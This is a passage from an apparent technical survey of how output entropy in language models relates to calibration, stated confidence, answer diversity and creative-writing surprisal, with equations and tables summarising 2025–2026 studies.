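$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p}\big[-\ln p(\hat y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\big[-\ln p(y \mid x)\big]$$

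Here $p$ is the model's distribution, $p^*$ is the distribution of human text, and $x$ is the prompt. The two sides correspond to the entropy and surprisal columns in the two-option table. The model's text becomes incoherent if the entropy is too high and repetitive if it is too low. Both sides are averages, so a model that is overconfident on some texts and underconfident on others could still pass this test.

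Cao and colleagues tested four families of base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model received the beginning of a Wikipedia article, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The model's average surprisal on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly from the first tokens to the last, while the entropy of its own text kept rising.

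This happens because a model is trained to predict the next token of human text but is used to continue its own text, where an odd token becomes part of the context and makes the following ones harder to predict. Cao and colleagues cite a proof that if a model has a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ from human text, its entropy at token $t$ can be off by as much as $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$, so small errors can build up into a large gap.

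A simplified model can be used to estimate whether more training data would help. It assumes that a language model's output becomes incoherent whenever it writes a token it saw only once in training. If the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, then after training on $m$ tokens, the chance of writing such a rare token is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. In ordinary text, $\alpha$ is about 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps. In code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5 and the exponent is about −0.33, so more data helps more.

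The measurements were similar. The gap between entropy and surprisal shrank as models grew, with an exponent of about −0.05 for text and −0.3 for code. A model ten times larger would have a gap about 11% smaller on text and 50% smaller on code. This is good evidence that scale alone won't soon fix the drift in prose, but three datasets are too few to confirm the explanation based on rare tokens.

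Larger models still write long, coherent texts because developers reduce their entropy in other ways. In these tests, instruction tuning and a lower temperature both reduced entropy, but they also raised the model's surprisal on human text, so the model covered less of what people write. The largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy.

Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their procedure adjusts each next-token probability as follows:

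$$p_\alpha(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto \exp\Big\{(1+\alpha_t)\ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \alpha_t\, H(Y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t})\Big\}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is a weight for position $t$, unrelated to the $\alpha$ above, and $H(Y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t})$ is the entropy of the rest of the text once the model has chosen $y_t$. If $\alpha_t$ is positive, the first term sharpens the distribution as a lower temperature would, while the second makes the model avoid tokens that lead to unpredictable continuations. The proof assumes another model can predict this future entropy accurately. The procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and every possible token, so it is far too slow to use.

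Base models can be well calibrated on short answers but have too much entropy in long texts, because errors build up as a text gets longer. Rising token entropy towards the end of a base model's essay may reflect this buildup rather than doubt about a particular claim.

### Stated confidence and token probability

The simplest alternative to entropy is to ask the model how confident it is. Unlike P(True), this verbalized confidence is a number that the model writes. It needs no extra samples and works with commercial models that don't expose their probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that stated confidence and token probability are not interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on either one and poorly on the other.

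More accurate models don't necessarily state better-calibrated confidence. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a comparison of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models had better (lower) Brier scores than the human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated random baseline.

Whether stated confidence is better than token probability can depend on how researchers measure them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets. They kept each model's answer, stated confidence and correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its token probability. They calculated this probability as the geometric mean across the answer's tokens.

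| Score for the same answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had a clearly higher AUROC than token probability after the bare question, but a lower one after the original prompt. Token probability had almost the same ECE in both cases, but its errors were in opposite directions. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question, where it was mostly too low, and 0.732 after the original prompt, where it was too high in all 20 combinations.

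By each metric, the winner changed with clear statistical support in eight of the 20 combinations. Most of the effect came from the instructions in the prompt. Telling the model to give only a short guess, without asking for a probability, was enough to remove the advantage of stated confidence in AUROC. A comparison that doesn't report its full prompt is therefore hard to interpret. If the model will use the score to decide whether to give an answer, Kim and Kang recommend computing token probability under the prompt that produced that answer.

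They also found that stated confidence depends only weakly on whether an answer is right. When they gave a model an answer to rate, its confidence was on average only 0.056 higher for the correct reference answer than for another model's wrong answer. It was equal for the two answers in 46% of pairs and higher for the wrong one in 22%. On TriviaQA, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with another changed the stated confidence by 0.114.

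Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, likewise found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than token probability in all four models they tested, including GPT-4o. But stated confidence helped predict which questions the models would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for token probability. It therefore contains some information that token probability doesn't, although this result doesn't show that the extra information helps predict errors.

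Agreement among samples, a third option, is well supported for base models that answer directly. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) also supports semantic calibration for long scientific answers. However, measuring agreement requires several generations per question, and the tests by Nakkiran and colleagues show that users can't assume it is calibrated after post-training or with chain-of-thought.

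### Recalibrating scores

If a score ranks answers well but its values are too high, researchers can correct the values afterwards using questions with known answers. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen to minimise ECE on those questions. Researchers use the result only as a measure of confidence, so the model's answer stays the same.

Kumaran and colleagues applied this to GPT-4o on four-option factual questions, using 1,000 separate questions to choose the constant. The best value was 4.1, which gave an ECE of 0.046. The same constant would turn the 99/1 model from the two-option table into a 75/25 model, much closer to its accuracy of 70%. This improvement in calibration would raise the model's entropy from 0.06 to 0.56 nats.

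Temperature scaling can't fix a confidence score that ranks answers badly. With two options, it leaves the ranking unchanged. With more, it can change the ranking, but only because the scaled score also depends on the probabilities of the other options. Temperature scaling worked well for GPT-4o partly because the model's token probabilities already had an AUROC of 0.90. For Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of only 0.62.

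A single constant also can't correct both underconfidence and overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, with chain-of-thought, the instruction-tuned models they tested were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on harder problems. Kim and Kang fitted a correction under one prompt, and it did not carry over to another.

Recalibration can also be applied to meanings. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) adds up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning, then corrects the totals using held-out cases. In its medical illustration, "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, for a total of 0.60. The correction might lower this to 0.51 if such totals were too high in the held-out cases. In tests with two models, probabilities derived from phrases were more accurate than the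 numbers the models printed when asked. The method requires someone to list the possible meanings in advance, which is feasible for a triage decision but not for an open question.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also reward a model for stating accurate confidence. The reward in Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, is $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. If the answer is right with probability $a$, the expected reward is

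$$a(2c - c^2) - (1-a)c^2 = 2ac - c^2$$

The expected reward is highest at $c = a$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The maximum is $a^2$, so the model also gains from answering more accurately. RLCR, a widely used method, uses an equivalent reward: one point for a right answer, minus the squared error of the stated confidence.

On factual questions, Guo and colleagues reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors they class as strongly overconfident fell from 89% to 4%.

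This training can fail if the model rarely states low confidence to begin with. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three models stated confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces, so it had few chances to reward low confidence. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

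Their remedy is to fine-tune the model, before reinforcement learning, on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. Each example's target confidence is the average of the model's success rate over 50 attempts at the question and the score for that particular attempt (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, a correct solution gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. Adding this step to RLCR reduced ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics benchmarks and raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863.

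Finlay and colleagues train a model to state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, it is trained to predict the share of its attempts that solve the problem. After answering, it is trained to predict whether that answer is right. The table shows results for the second estimate in their 7-billion-parameter model, and Wang and colleagues' results for RLCR with the extra fine-tuning.

| Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
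|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay and colleagues, mathematics | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| Finlay and colleagues, TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| Finlay and colleagues, SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 0.344 | 0.086 | 0.719 | 0.863 |
| Wang and colleagues, other tasks | 0.469 | 0.182 | 0.657 | 0.713 |

All these models were trained only on mathematics. The first row is probably somewhat optimistic, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test problems to choose the best version of each model. In their study, rewarding only correct answers did not improve stated confidence. After that training, the 7-billion-parameter model's stated confidence distinguished right from wrong answers on mathematics about as well as chance (AUROC 0.502).

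The gains are smaller on other kinds of questions. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model answered only 5% correctly, and after training its stated confidence was still off by about 30 percentage points on average. Before using a model's stated confidence in a new field, developers need to check it against known answers from that field.

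## Diversity: whether lower entropy means fewer distinct answers

Diversity here means how many distinct answers a model gives to one prompt and how evenly it spreads its responses over them. Suppose a model is asked ten times for a birthday present idea and suggests a book nine times and a plant once. It has given two distinct answers, the same number as if it had suggested each five times. The entropy over answers is 0.33 nats in the uneven case and 0.69 in the even one, or an effective number of 1.4 and 2.0 answers. The calculation is the same as for semantic entropy, but here a high value is desirable.

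Responses can vary in wording or in ideas, within one model or across several. A single model's entropy doesn't measure how much its answers overlap with those of other models. For example, if ten models each suggest the same present every time, and no two models suggest the same one, each model has zero entropy, but together they offer ten ideas.

### Variety of wording and variety of ideas

If every response expresses one idea, sequence entropy splits exactly into two parts:

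$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{idea}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{idea})$$

The first part is the entropy over ideas, and the second is the average entropy of the wording once the idea is fixed. Either can change without the other, as in these invented models, where all ideas and wordings are equally likely.

| Suggestions for a present | Sequence entropy (nats) | Entropy over ideas (nats) | Effective number of ideas |
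|---|---|---|---|
| Four ideas, 10 wordings each | 3.69 | 1.39 | 4 |
| Four ideas, one wording each | 1.39 | 1.39 | 4 |
| Four ideas, 40 wordings each | 5.08 | 1.39 | 4 |
| One idea, 160 wordings | 5.08 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a model can express each idea in ten equally likely wordings. If training reduces the ten wordings to one, sequence entropy falls by 2.30 nats, but users lose no ideas. If training instead increases the ten wordings to 40, entropy rises by 1.39 nats, but users gain no ideas. A model with one idea and 40 equally likely wordings has the same sequence entropy as a model with four equally likely ideas and ten wordings for each.

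Real models can also lose variety of form without losing variety of content. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, asked models to write any program that accepts a given kind of input. They ran the programs on test inputs and treated two as equivalent if all their outputs matched. Programs from models with preference tuning, such as direct preference optimisation, varied less in text and structure but not in what they computed. This was partly because more of them worked. Among working programs alone, those from preference-tuned models were less varied, but there were enough extra ones to make up for it.

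Rewording a prompt can make the embeddings of responses more varied without clearly adding distinct ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled the effective rank of the responses, a measure of how many directions their embeddings spread in. But when a language model sorted the responses by core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant, although the most common idea became less dominant. The count of ideas is also imprecise, because the labelling model failed to classify about twice as many responses as it did without the poet instruction.

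### The branching factor

The branching factor converts entropy per token into a number of choices. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define it as

$$B = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\Big)$$

where $N$ is the length of the response in tokens and $x$ is the prompt. In the tree of possible responses, $e^{H}$ is the effective number of complete paths. $B$ is the number of equally likely branches at each token that would produce that many paths. A 100-token response with a sequence entropy of 69 nats has a branching factor of $e^{0.69}$, or about 2.

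Yang and colleagues estimate it from 50 sampled responses per prompt. For short responses, they compute the full next-token entropy at every position. For long ones, they average the surprisal of the sampled tokens instead, which saves memory. One token's surprisal can be far from the entropy at its position, but the differences average out over a long text, and about 20 tokens were enough in their tests. As with semantic entropy, small samples make the estimate too low.

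Post-training lowered the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. The drop was largest at the start of a response, where it could fall from 12 to 1.2, leaving little more than one plausible token. In one set of published checkpoints, the branching factor for story writing was 4.05 for the base model, 2.35 after fine-tuning on example responses and 2.17 after preference training. Fine-tuning accounted for most of that drop, but preference training had the larger effect on the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model.

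The opening words seem to cause much of the drop. Yang and colleagues let a small instruction-tuned model supply single words wherever a large base model was unsure. Most of these words came early in the response, and they lowered the base model's branching factor. The format of the prompt matters too. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that chat templates make responses to open-ended prompts more alike, even at high temperatures.

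The branching factor usually falls further as a response continues, but Cao and colleagues found that entropy rises over the course of a base model's text. The most likely explanation is the sampling method. Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, which excludes many of the odd tokens that Cao and colleagues blame for the rise.

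Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the branching factor can't distinguish a new idea from a new wording. It also rose sharply when they replaced the preceding text with random tokens, which contain no ideas. Because it depends on how a model divides text into tokens, they recommend comparing only models that share a tokenizer, such as the base and tuned versions of one model.

The branching factor is more useful for predicting whether sampling settings will matter. On science and mathematics questions, raising the temperature and removing the cutoff for unlikely tokens lowered the accuracy of the base model Llama-3-70B from 78.0% to 63.5%. For the instruction-tuned version, which has fewer plausible alternatives at each step, accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

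### Output length and Canopy Entropy

Fine-tuned models often write longer responses, and length distorts many measures of diversity. A longer text repeats more words, for example, so its share of distinct words falls even if its content is just as varied. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* therefore proposes Canopy Entropy, which includes uncertainty about when the response will end:

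$$\mathrm{CE} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(N\mid x) + H(Y_{1:N}\mid x, N)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty about length, and the second is the uncertainty about content once the length is known. Canopy Entropy is therefore sequence entropy averaged over prompts. The branching factor divides the content term by length.

The researchers compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on four tasks, with 100 prompts per task and 100 responses per prompt. The table shows some of the results.

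| Task and model | Branching factor, base | Branching factor, tuned | Canopy Entropy, base (nats) | Canopy Entropy, tuned (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 1.23 | 1.16 | 56 | 41 |
| Mathematics, Gemma-3-12B | 4.98 | 1.15 | 487 | 57 |
| Stories, Qwen3-8B | 4.03 | 2.11 | 445 | 454 |
| Stories, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.24 | 3.07 | 1,320 | 471 |
| Stories, Gemma-3-12B | 8.68 | 2.16 | 692 | 892 |

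The branching factor fell in all 12 combinations of model and task, by between 6% and 82%. Canopy Entropy rose in only two, both for stories. Gemma's 29% increase is clear, but Qwen's 2% increase is within the margin of error. The paper's figures imply that Gemma's average story grew from about 330 to 1,120 tokens, so total entropy rose even though entropy per token fell.

These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues because the branching factor describes the average step, while Canopy Entropy describes the whole response, so one can fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues found the lower branching factor at matching positions from the first tokens onwards, so length doesn't explain it.

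Neither measure counts distinct ideas. An entropy of 892 nats corresponds to $e^{892}$ equally likely stories, but they could all have the same plot.

The researchers measured semantic diversity as the average embedding distance between responses. They estimated its relation to entropy per token, controlling for length, task, prompt and model family. Fine-tuning nearly tripled the regression slope (not the correlation coefficient), from 0.688 to 2.011. The researchers conclude that fine-tuned models convert uncertainty into diverse meanings more efficiently.

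Diversity rose more steeply with entropy in the fine-tuned models, but their responses were less diverse than the base models' at average entropy and the same length. The steeper slope makes this gap wider at lower entropies. The fine-tuned models also had a narrower range of entropy, with averages of 0.04 to 1.12 nats per token across tasks, compared with 0.21 to 2.25 for the base models. If diversity levels off at high entropy, models that operate only at low entropy will have a steeper slope even if they produce no more diversity than other models at the same entropy.

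The evidence that fine-tuning redistributes entropy is more direct. In base models, longer responses usually had less entropy per token. Fine-tuning weakened or reversed this pattern in 11 of the 12 combinations. For Qwen3-8B on coding, the correlation between length and entropy per token rose from -0.41 to 0.61. The extra length in the tuned model's responses was therefore not just predictable filler, although this alone doesn't show that longer responses contained more ideas.

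### Counting distinct answers

The most direct way to measure diversity is to sample several responses and count the different ones. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two responses as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one.

The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of responses and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. They report that it matched the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs, though the figure in an appendix is 71%. They then sampled ten responses per prompt from each of 20 models at a temperature of 1.

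| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Combined score for novelty and quality (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Smaller models tended to give more distinct answers, but not always more useful ones. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers but scored below GPT-4o on a measure that also accounted for quality.

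Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts themselves, and their answers were more diverse than those of most leading models. They expect this to understate human diversity because they all work or study at the same institution. When they kept a model's earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models gave roughly as many distinct answers as the researchers had. A low count from independent samples therefore doesn't show that a model can produce only a few distinct answers.

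These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones also repeat answers. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city.

Repetition isn't always a fault. As Zhang, Diddee and colleagues point out, one person asked repeatedly to name the best car would probably give the same answer every time, while a crowd would give many. NoveltyBench measures how varied a model's answers are, but not how much variety its users want.

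### Similarity across models

If different models give the same answers, switching between them won't add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' responses were on 100 open-ended prompts. They sampled 50 responses per prompt from each model and compared the embeddings. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity within one model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

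These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. Responses to unrelated prompts have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but they are not a matched baseline, because any two responses to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. The revised version of the paper acknowledges this mismatch.

Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so the lowest average similarities between models are no higher than one would expect from different ideas. There is still some repetition within models. In one test by Jiang and colleagues, 61% of response pairs from the same model had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas.

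Labelling the ideas gives a clearer result than embeddings do. Jiang and colleagues described responses to a request for a metaphor about time as forming two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of those responses, from 43 models. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. The responses had one dominant idea and many rare ones, so they were, if anything, more concentrated than two groups would suggest. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own experiment, time was also one of the least diverse of the 12 topics.

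It is unclear whether people would give more varied answers, since the river is an old human metaphor for time too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Getting more distinct answers

A higher temperature adds variety, but much of it can be useless. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore measure diversity among valid answers only:

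$$\mathrm{Div}(p) = \frac{e^{H(\tilde p)}}{|V|}$$

Here $V$ is the set of valid answers and $\tilde p$ is the model's distribution after removing invalid ones. If a model is asked to name a US state and its entropy over real states is 2.30 nats, it effectively uses 10 of the 50, so its score is 0.20. Made-up states would raise its total entropy but not this score.

In tests of 14 models, valid and invalid next tokens were mixed together far down the probability ranking. Raising the temperature therefore produces more invalid tokens along with valid alternatives, and no cutoff for unlikely tokens separates the two cleanly. The problem gets worse over several tokens, because one invalid token can ruin the whole response. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking valid tokens above invalid ones.

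Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the lost diversity to the ratings used in preference training. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal ratings for correctness, people tended to rate the more typical response as more helpful, where typical means more probable under a base model. Let $\alpha$ be the weight of this preference in the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Among equally good responses, the ideal trained model $\pi$ then has

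$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. With $\gamma = 3$, three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at 78%, 17% and 5%. All three are still possible, but the effective number of jokes falls from 2.8 to 1.9.

Verbalized Sampling gets more varied answers by asking a model for several responses at once, each with a probability. The most typical reply to such a request is a varied list rather than one stereotyped answer. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct requests and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. When asked in this way to name US states, Claude 4 Sonnet stated probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus, whereas direct requests kept returning a few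 states such as California and Texas.

Asking for a list may increase diversity more than asking for probabilities does. In a test of up to 50 answers to simple questions, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o covered 90% of the possible answers when asked simply to list them all. Coverage fell to 84% when the prompt also asked for probabilities, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached 69%. A plain request for a list is the better default for someone who wants many options.

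Stated probabilities are more useful when the answers need to follow a particular distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that models may state the right proportions but fail to follow them when sampling. A developer can have the model write down the distribution and use ordinary software to sample from it.

Lists also weaken the link between entropy and diversity. If a model returns the same list of five jokes every time, its sequence entropy is zero, but the user still sees five different jokes.

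### Choosing a measure

A fall in entropy per token is a good reason to check whether a model's answers contain fewer distinct ideas, but only comparing the answers can show whether they do. The right measure depends on what the developer wants to know.

| Question | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Will changing the sampling settings affect the output much? | Branching factor | Compare only models with the same tokenizer |
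| How large is the space of complete responses? | Canopy Entropy | Longer texts can raise it without adding ideas |
| How many different answers will a user get by asking again? | Count of distinct answers, with their effective number to show evenness | Ten samples can miss rare ideas, and the classifier makes mistakes |
| Do people who use different models get the same ideas? | Effective number of ideas across all the models' responses, with the share of the most common idea | Comparing models with people requires human answers to the same prompts |
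| How many options does one list contain? | Count of distinct valid answers within the list | Entropy across repeated lists doesn't measure this |

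## Creativity: surprise, novelty and value

Psychologists usually define creative work as both novel and valuable, meaning good or useful. Output entropy bears only on novelty. A program that picks every token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has the maximum entropy, $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ nats per token, but it writes nonsense. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues note in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* that if randomness were enough for creativity, nothing would be more interesting than noise.

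Zou and Xu (2026) propose in *Calibrated Surprise* that good writing makes surprising choices that the rest of the work supports, and that a surprise without support is noise. For example, a crime story may reveal that the narrator is the murderer, or that the murderer is someone the story has never mentioned. Both endings may be equally hard to predict, but only the narrator's guilt can follow from clues planted earlier.

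A work's novelty also depends on what it is compared with. *Creative Priming* (2026) uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new in human history. Entropy compares a model's possible answers only with each other, so it can't show that an idea is new to anyone else.

### Surprisal in professional and model-written fiction

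The largest test of whether models write with too little entropy is Sui (2026), *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*. It covers 28 models and two sets of human stories: fiction published in *The New Yorker* from 2010 to 2019, and Tell-Me-A-Story, a collection skilled writers produced in workshops.

Sui cut each story into sentences. At each cut, a model received the whole story so far and wrote a continuation with as many tokens as the writer's next sentence. The same model then scored its own continuation and the writer's sentence. This gave 9,074 pairs per model for the *New Yorker* stories and 22,992 for the workshop stories.

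The writers' sentences had a median surprisal per token 2.03 to 3.90 times that of the model's own sentences. On the *New Yorker* stories, for instance, surprisal under the base model OLMo-2-7B was about 1.1 nats per token for its own sentences and about 2.4 for the writers'.

Sui puts more weight on a second measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the amount by which the story so far makes a continuation easier to predict:

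$$\mathrm{PMI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ln P(t_i \mid c, t_{<i}) - \ln P(t_i \mid t_{<i})\big]$$

Here $c$ is the story so far and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the tokens of the continuation. For every model, the writers' sentences had lower PMI than the model's sentences, by 1.44 to 2.60 nats per token. Sui concludes that models rely too heavily on the context and choose the most obvious next step, whereas writers depart from it.

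Post-training usually widened the gap. The surprisal ratio rose significantly in 18 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset that allowed a comparison between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. For Gemma-3-4B, it rose from 2.21 to 3.90 on the *New Yorker* stories, but it hardly changed for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. The effect was smaller in larger models. Instruction tuning raised the ratio by 38% for OLMo-2-7B and by 8% for OLMo-2-32B. The PMI difference widened significantly in 14 of the 22 combinations.

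The surprisal gap also appears outside fiction. In a further test of eight instruction-tuned models, the median ratio was 3.11 for creative writing, 3.07 for student essays and 3.31 for news. Only the PMI difference was larger for creative writing, at −2.15 compared with about −1.7 for the other two.

### A surprisal gap without an entropy gap

These results don't show that human writers have higher entropy than models. Let $p$ be the writer's distribution over continuations and $q$ the model's. The model's average surprisal on its own text is its entropy, $H(q)$. Its average surprisal on the writer's text is a cross-entropy, which includes the mismatch between the two distributions. The gap is therefore

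$$\underbrace{H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}_{\text{writer's text}} \;-\; \underbrace{H(q)}_{\text{model's text}}$$

and it can be large even if $H(p)$ and $H(q)$ are equal. Suppose that a character can do one of three things next, with these invented probabilities:

| What the character does | Writer | Model, given the story | Model, without the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confesses | 70% | 10% | 33% |
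| Lies | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Leaves | 10% | 70% | 33% |

The writer and the model both have an entropy of 0.80 nats. But the writer's choices have an average surprisal of 1.97 nats under the model, about 2.5 times that of the model's own choices, which is within the range Sui reports. The writer is as predictable as the model but prefers a different continuation. A writer who always chose the confession would have an entropy of zero and produce an even larger gap.

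A published story contains only one continuation of each passage, so nobody can estimate the writer's entropy from it. A direct test would need many writers to continue the same opening.

There is also some evidence that human text is not much more spread out than a base model's predictions. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, calculated the temperature at which the base model Qwen3-14B would have been most likely to produce a given text. His equations imply that at a temperature of exactly 1, the text's total surprisal equals the sum of the model's next-token entropies along it. The average temperature was 1.01 for poetry, 1.02 for film reviews and 1.10 for jokes.

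Mikhaylovskiy argues that jokes need a flatter distribution than computer code (which averaged 0.92) because jokes are more creative. His other figures don't support this explanation. News and school mathematics problems had averages about as high as jokes, and poetry had a lower average than Wikipedia articles.

Sui's base models gave human sentences more than twice the surprisal of their own, which is hard to reconcile with these temperatures. It is also hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' work on entropy calibration, where base models had too much entropy in long texts. The studies used different material, and Mikhaylovskiy did not test literary fiction. The scoring may also matter, because Sui recorded the model's own surprisal during generation and scored the human text separately.

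### PMI and a separate evaluator

Sui acknowledges that a model has an advantage when scoring its own text, but argues that PMI cancels it by subtracting the surprisal without the story. The subtraction does help with rare words, which are improbable with or without the story, but it doesn't remove the mismatch between writer and model. If $r$ is the model's distribution without the story, the expected PMI is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r)$ for the model's text and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ for the writer's, so the mismatch, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, still lowers the writer's score.

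In the confession example, the PMI is 0.30 nats for the model's choices and −0.87 for the writer's, which is 1.17 lower. Yet both have the same entropy and differ from the no-story distribution by the same amount. The model sampled its text from its predictions given the story, so the story is bound to make that text easier for it to predict.

Sui also found that raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 made the PMI difference two to three times as large for all four models tested. If low entropy caused the difference, a higher temperature should have shrunk it.

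Conditional PMI, another of Sui's measures, subtracts the no-story term only for tokens with a surprisal above 2 nats. It is hard to interpret. Under the definition Sui uses, each of these tokens contributes its PMI with the sign reversed, so a low score can mean that the story helped *more* with the surprising tokens. When models scored their own text, the difference between writers and models was positive for some models and negative for others.

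The separate evaluator is a much better check. Sui had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct score the continuations of four other models, along with the writers' sentences. The table shows the results for the *New Yorker* stories. The last column gives the difference between the median PMI for human text and the median PMI for model text.

| Model that wrote the continuation | Surprisal ratio, self-scored | Surprisal ratio, separate evaluator | PMI difference, self-scored | PMI difference, separate evaluator |
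|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.28 | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.42 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 3.30 | 1.02 | −2.20 | −0.46 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.90 | 1.14 | −1.95 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.29 | 1.14 | −1.87 | −0.62 |

Most of the surprisal gap disappeared. The PMI gap shrank less, as Sui says, but it still lost between two thirds and four fifths of its size. On the workshop stories, the surprisal ratios were 1.03 to 1.16. The gap kept the same direction on both datasets, so professional fiction is probably somewhat less predictable to an outside model than these models' continuations are. The headline figure of two to four times mostly comes from models scoring their own text.

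The effect of post-training has better support. In Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, a base model from another family scored short stories written by models at each stage of training, so no model scored its own writing. Its surprisal per token was 7% to 9% lower for stories by post-trained OLMo-2 models than for stories by their base model, and 24% to 25% lower in the Zephyr family. This agrees with other researchers' finding that models give a narrower range of answers after post-training.

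### Whether surprising writing is better

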